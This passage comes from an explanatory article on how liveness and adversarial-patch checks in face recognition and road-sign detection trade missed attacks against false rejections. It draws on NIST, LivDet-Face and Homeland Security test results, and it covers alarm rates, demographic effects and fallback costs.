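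With one sensor, both chances would be 20%, so the second sensor makes one attack harder and the other easier. The task is simpler for a door that opens only when every check accepts the visitor. An additional sensor can't make impersonation easier there, but it gives someone who wants to lock staff out another device to disrupt.

The calculation doesn't apply when a single neural network processes the raw data from both sensors, because there are then no separate answers to combine by a fixed rule. It also assumes that the sensors fail independently. In Cao and colleagues' tests, they failed together because the object was designed to fool both.

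For a door, the argument that an extra check makes attacks harder is therefore the stronger one, as long as the door opens only when that check also passes. For a car, a second sensor helps against hidden obstacles only if the car acts on its detections even when the camera detects nothing, and this makes false obstacles easier to create. In both cases, the evidence does not support assuming that a second sensor will stop an attacker who has studied the whole system.

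### What independence costs

Cameras are much cheaper than lidar, and an infrared camera for faces usually needs its own lamp. The manufacturer also has to keep the sensors aligned. Suppose a car's camera and lidar are one degree out of line. At 30 metres, the lidar's position for a sign is off by

$$30 \times \tan 1^\circ \approx 0.52 \text{ metres}$$

which is more than two-thirds of the width of a 75-centimetre stop sign. Many systems match detections by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. For two boxes of the sign's size, this gives about 0.18. If the system requires at least 0.5, it will treat the sign and the lidar's plate as different objects, and a consistency check may report an attack when there is none.

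A sensor may also behave differently from the one in the tests. Xie and colleagues designed their ink for cameras that record light at 850 nanometres, and warn that it may work less well at other wavelengths, such as 810. This could help a defender who uses an unusual camera, but a good result for a check on one camera may not apply to another.

Extra hardware doesn't help if the adversarial object is ordinary in everything the sensor measures. Cohen and Sharif attached their printed patterns to three-dimensional frames with the same depth as normal glasses, so a depth camera can't tell the two apart. Make-up adds almost no depth and doesn't change how the wearer moves. Near-infrared cameras are a partial exception because cosmetics tend to affect their images less. An infrared recognition model may therefore still identify someone whose make-up fools a colour one.

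## How often do these checks reject honest users and ordinary signs?

Most checks give each image a suspicion score and reject it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but rejects more honest users, so a low rate of missed attacks means little without the rate of false rejections at the same threshold.

### One threshold, two error rates

In 2023, Ngan and colleagues at NIST measured this trade-off for 82 algorithms from 45 developers, using about 21,000 genuine photos and 20,000 photos of attacks. The tests used only ordinary colour images, so they didn't cover checks that rely on a depth camera, flashes of coloured light or asking the user to blink.

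NIST reported the results at two settings. One rejects 1% of genuine photos, which suits an automated border gate, where nearly all travellers are honest and staff are scarce. The other misses 1% of attacks, which suits access to a bank account, where fraud is expensive. The table gives results for one kind of impersonation attack. NIST did not disclose which kind, to discourage developers from tuning their software to it.

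| Algorithm | Attacks missed when it rejects 1% of genuine photos | Genuine photos rejected when it misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao Brain, version 001 | 7% | 10.5% |
| ID R&D, version 001 | 10% | 8.2% |
| STCON, version 001 | 13% | 34.6% |
| Kakao Brain, version 000 | 31% | 71.9% |
| iProov, version 000 | 100% | 6.9% |

The best Kakao Brain algorithm had to reject ten times as many honest users to reduce missed attacks from 7% to 1%. The iProov algorithm had the best result of all 82 in the right-hand column but tied for the worst in the middle one, probably because it failed to process 1.6% of the genuine photos. NIST counted each failure as a rejection, so the algorithm could stay within the 1% limit on rejections only at a threshold that accepted everything it did process, including every attack.

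The trade-off also depends on the attack. In a separate test of attempts to evade recognition, an algorithm from Kasikorn Labs had to reject 12.6% of genuine photos to catch 99% of printed and on-screen photos. When NIST zoomed in so that the edges of the paper or tablet were out of view, it had to reject 57.4%. For another undisclosed type of evasion attack, every algorithm missed at least 62% of attacks when it rejected 1% of genuine photos.

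The genuine photos showed cooperative people with neutral expressions, roughly centred in front of a fixed camera. Rejection rates are likely to be higher when people photograph themselves with handheld phones in poor light.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's login system receives a million attempts, of which 100 are attacks. Its check catches 90% of attacks and rejects 1% of honest users:

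$$100 \times 0.90 + 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 90 + 9{,}999 = 10{,}089 \text{ alarms}$$

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about one in 112, are real. A guard who investigates them all will probably start to assume each new alarm is false. The table shows what happens if the check or the number of attacks changes.

| Attacks per million attempts | Attacks caught | Honest users rejected | Total alarms | Real alarms |
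|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 1% | 54,500 | 82.6% |

Detecting every attack would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because honest users cause almost all alarms. Rejecting fewer honest users raises that share much more. The last row could describe a bank during an organised fraud campaign, when the same check produces mostly real alarms.

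Attacks made up almost half of the photos in NIST's test. The two error rates can be applied to a real system if its users and attackers resemble those in the test, but the share of alarms that are real has to be recalculated for each system.

### Similar averages, different checks

The organisers of a 2024 competition ranked its entries by the average of APCER and BPCER. Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, report the results of nine algorithms on 2,235 genuine images and 15,277 images of attacks, including prints, screens, masks and projected faces. The organisers announced a fixed threshold in advance. These are five of the entries:

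| Entry | APCER | BPCER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous winner | 8.52% | 1.34% | 4.93% |
| IDLiveFace, from ID R&D | 0.46% | 10.60% | 5.53% |
| West Virginia University, version 2 | 0.88% | 18.93% | 9.90% |
| Aeminium, from the University of Coimbra | 2.78% | 48.23% | 25.50% |
| University of Ljubljana | 5.17% | 98.27% | 51.72% |

The Ljubljana entry missed fewer attacks than the winner, but only because it rejected almost everyone. Software that rejected every image would have had a slightly lower average error rate, 50%. The team had trained its entry on videos of 17 people, which was probably too few.

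The top two entries have similar averages but would suit different operators. In a million attempts that included 100 attacks, the winner would miss about nine attacks and reject 13,400 honest users, while IDLiveFace would probably miss at most one attack but reject 106,000 honest users. The winner also missed 35.07% of faces projected onto a flat surface, which its overall APCER doesn't show. The order might have changed with a different threshold, so the ranking doesn't show which algorithm is better in general.

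The competition also tested one complete device, made by Dermalog, which combines a thermal sensor with a colour and depth camera. It missed 5 of 80 attacks and rejected none of 33 genuine presentations. With so few genuine presentations, its actual false rejection rate could be as high as 9%. The organisers attribute the missed attacks mainly to masks warmed to body temperature.

*Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) covers a newer test conducted with Clarkson University, one of the organisers in 2024. Mitek owns ID R&D, which makes IDLiveFace. A good result in such a benchmark helps a buyer only if it is reported with both error rates and the threshold.

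### Checks in series

An operator worried about adversarial glasses may add a patch detector to an existing liveness check. An honest user then has to pass both. If the liveness check rejects 2% of honest users, the patch detector rejects 3%, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

$$1-(1-0.02)(1-0.03) = 0.0494 = 4.94\%$$

Whether the two checks' errors are independent makes little difference to the combined false rejection rate. It is 3% if everyone who fails the liveness check also fails the patch detector, and 5% if nobody fails both. But false rejections add up as the operator installs more checks. Five independent checks that each reject 2% of honest users together reject 9.6%, and the recognition model will fail to match some of the rest.

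Aeminium's entry in the 2024 competition had a BPCER of 48.23%, meaning it rejected nearly half of the genuine images. It combined five detectors, for attacks such as prints, replays and masks, and used the highest of their five suspicion scores, so any one detector could reject an image. Its developers blame this rule for the high BPCER.

Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four algorithms and applied a single threshold to the total. If one algorithm wrongly flags a genuine photo, the other three scores can then outweigh its score. For the attack in the first table, the combination missed 0.4% of attacks while rejecting 1% of genuine photos, compared with 7% for the best single algorithm. The team had chosen algorithms that did well in the same test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The combination is also slow, since the four algorithms' median times add up to about 11 seconds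 per photo if they run one after another.

A second attempt can help honest users. If failures were independent between attempts, a 4.94% rejection rate would leave only 0.24% of honest users rejected twice. Retrying helps when the first photo was blurred, but a user whose headscarf or face shape caused the first rejection will probably fail again. A second attempt also gives attackers another chance.

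### Homeland Security's tests

In the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 test of liveness checks, 661 volunteers took selfies on iOS and Android devices, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. The department wanted systems to keep both the share of attacks accepted (APCER) and the share of honest users rejected (BPCER) below 3%.

None of the six active systems, which require the user to do something, met the limit for BPCER, although two of them detected every attack. BPCER ranged from 3.5% to 58.6% across systems and phones. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the median active system accepted 85% of honest users.

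Passive systems seemed to do better. Nine of 15 met the limit for BPCER, and the median system rejected no honest users, although the worst rejected 38%. The comparison with active systems is not entirely fair, because the department tested passive systems on images it already had, so their rates may leave out people who struggle to take a usable picture.

The 2025 test produced a different pattern. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that two of six active systems met the limit for rejecting honest users (BPCER), now 5%, and three met the limit for accepting attacks (APCER). Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the BPCER limit but only one met the APCER limit.

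The table lists the systems for which both rates have been published. The 2024 figures come from a company announcement described in Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo*.

| Test | System | Type | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Paravision | Passive | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
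| 2025 | Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 2025 | Unnamed | Active | 0% | About 6% |

The department kept the vendors' names secret, but companies with good results then identified themselves, so the named results make the market look better than it is. Paravision (2026) claims that its system outperformed the best active one in both security and user experience. It did outperform Idemia's active system in both, but the unnamed active system missed no attacks.

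### Which people the checks reject

Age made the clearest difference in the 2024 Homeland Security test. Active systems failed for 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. The failure rate was significantly higher for older users in 10 of 12 combinations of system and phone. The published results do not establish the cause, though older people may have had more trouble following the instructions.

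The department found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone among the active systems. For each demographic group, one or two of the 15 passive systems had a significantly different error rate. A buyer therefore needs the results for the particular product, because a problem with one product may not show in the average.

Ngan and colleagues also compared rejection rates by race and sex. They set each algorithm to reject about 3% of white men and measured its rejection rate for other groups. The results varied between algorithms, and no group consistently did worse. Some groups were small, which makes their rates uncertain. A 3% rate among the 665 photos of Asian men means about 20 rejections, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 4.6%. The test excluded checks that flash coloured light. These could be less reliable on darker skin, which reflects less light.

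False rejections go uncounted when a test defines ordinary items, such as medical masks, as attacks. NIST's test for dodging included 1,209 photos of people in surgical or fabric masks and counted the masks as attacks. Two algorithms flagged all of these photos while rejecting 1% or fewer of the genuine ones. A hospital that used either algorithm at its doors would probably reject masked nurses too. The same problem applies to make-up, since the dataset on which Taraghi and colleagues tested their disguise detector counts ordinary cosmetics as an attack.

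Some checks have built-in rules that exclude certain users:

- Dermalog's device calculates a score only when nothing covers the face, so a person in a medical mask or a veil may get no result.
- West Virginia University's video check treats a heart rate of 40 to 100 beats per minute as genuine and anything outside that range as a sign of an attack. Someone who has just run up the stairs could fail it.
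- A check that asks for a smile or a blink may reject a person with facial paralysis.

NIST published no separate rates for people with glasses, head coverings or facial differences. Reflections on glasses can hide eye movements, and a head covering may leave too little bare skin for a pulse check. Apple's reported allowance for glasses in Face ID made the phone easier to use for people who wear them but weakened its liveness check. Developers could measure these problems by testing the same people with and without each item. They could also report rejections per person as well as per photo, because a 2% rejection rate is much worse if the same 2% of employees are rejected every time.

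The phone also matters, as Homeland Security found in 2024 that error rates varied significantly between devices. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, ID R&D's passive system detected every attack and met the 3% limit for BPCER on both Android phones in the test. An operator whose customers have older phones would need to test those as well. Igene and colleagues suggest that some of the high BPCERs in their competition came from software that couldn't find a face or rejected the image for poor quality, which is more likely with a poor camera.

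### Graffiti, stickers and snow on signs

Research on road signs offers much less evidence about false alarms. SentiNet wrongly flagged 13.1% of ordinary stop signs. At that rate, a car that passed 20 stop signs a day would get two or three false alarms daily.

The rejection rate is likely to be higher for signs with graffiti or stickers. The next table shows how four kinds of check are likely to respond, based on how each one works.

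| On or near an ordinary sign | Check for varied shades or sharp edges | Check for a mismatch with the surroundings | Check of the sign's shape | Check of the region's effect on the recognition model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti across the symbol | False alarm likely | False alarm likely | No alarm if the outline is visible | Alarm if it changes the answer |
| Small plain sticker | Alarm unlikely | False alarm possible | No alarm | Alarm unlikely |
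| Snow over half the sign | Alarm unlikely | False alarm possible | False alarm likely | Alarm possible if the symbol is partly hidden |
| Colourful shop logo beside the sign | False alarm likely | False alarm likely | No alarm if the software separates it from the sign | Alarm unlikely |

A detector can't reliably separate harmless graffiti from an attack by appearance alone. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to look like street art or vandalism, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would probably flag real vandalism too. The effect of the markings on the recognition model is a better basis for an alarm. If ordinary graffiti makes the model misread a stop sign, the car needs a warning even though nobody intended an attack.

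Combining several frames with a k-of-n rule reduces false alarms from blur, but not from a sticker that is visible in every frame.

### Accuracy lost when there is no attack

A defence that repairs images can cause errors without raising an alarm. Ma and colleagues warn that methods that find and remove patches may also remove harmless regions, and repainting the image can alter the digits on a speed-limit sign.

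How much these defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images depends on what the model has to recognise. The spectral defence from Zhang and colleagues barely reduced accuracy in detecting people, and PatchCleanser reduced it only slightly on general photos. But on German road signs, a model misread about five times as many ordinary signs with PatchCleanser as without it.

A defence can even leave a detector less accurate than the attack alone does. Zheng and colleagues compared patch defences on several detectors, of which YOLOv7 was the least affected by the patches. Its average precision on the attacked images was 65.14 with no defence, 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender. The defences probably removed or altered parts of the picture that the detector needed. A defence that does well on average across detectors, as NutNet did, may therefore not help every one.

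### After a rejection

The number of false rejections an operator can accept depends on how rejected users are handled. At a border gate, they go to an officer for a manual check. Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive in an hour and each manual check takes two minutes. If the system wrongly rejects 1% of them, the manual checks take 20 minutes of staff time, which one officer can handle. If it wrongly rejects 10.5%, the checks take three and a half hours, so the airport needs four officers. Ngan and colleagues likewise suggest limiting this error rate (BPCER) to a level that the available staff can manage.

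Operators can also compare the burden of the fallback with the harm from a successful attack. In a million attempts, 100 of them attacks, the best Kakao Brain algorithm in the first table would miss seven attacks and reject 9,999 honest users at its lenient setting. At its strict setting, it would miss one attack and reject about 105,000 honest users. The strict setting would therefore stop six more attacks but reject about 95,000 more honest users, or about 15,800 for each additional attack stopped.

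If a rejected user only has to take another selfie, and the operator values the user's time at 10 cents, preventing one attack costs about $1,600. If a human has to review every rejection at $5 each, preventing one attack costs about $79,000. A bank that loses $5,000 in a typical successful attack should choose the strict setting in the first case and the lenient one in the second, assuming that the second selfie usually works. Neither calculation includes the harm to someone who fails every time and has no other way to reach their money.

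The fallback also has to be secure. If a rejected user can log in with a four-digit PIN, an attacker who knows the PIN can fail the face check on purpose. A stricter threshold then inconveniences honest users without stopping the attacker.

A user whose selfie is wrongly rejected can take another, but a car has only a few seconds to act. After a false alarm, it may drive past a real stop sign, or brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. If a car passes 40 signs a day, a 1% false rejection rate means about 146 rejections a year. That could be acceptable if an up-to-date map supplied the missing information each time, but not if each rejection caused sudden braking.

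The best fallback depends on the sign. When a check rejects a speed-limit reading, the car can usually keep to the lower of the old and new limits. When it rejects a stop sign, the car can slow down gently and prepare to stop while it consults the map and looks for crossing traffic. These fallbacks make false rejections less dangerous, so the manufacturer can use a stricter threshold, but they also let an attacker slow traffic with a fake stop sign. The car can also alert the driver, but that works only if the driver is paying attention and has time to respond.
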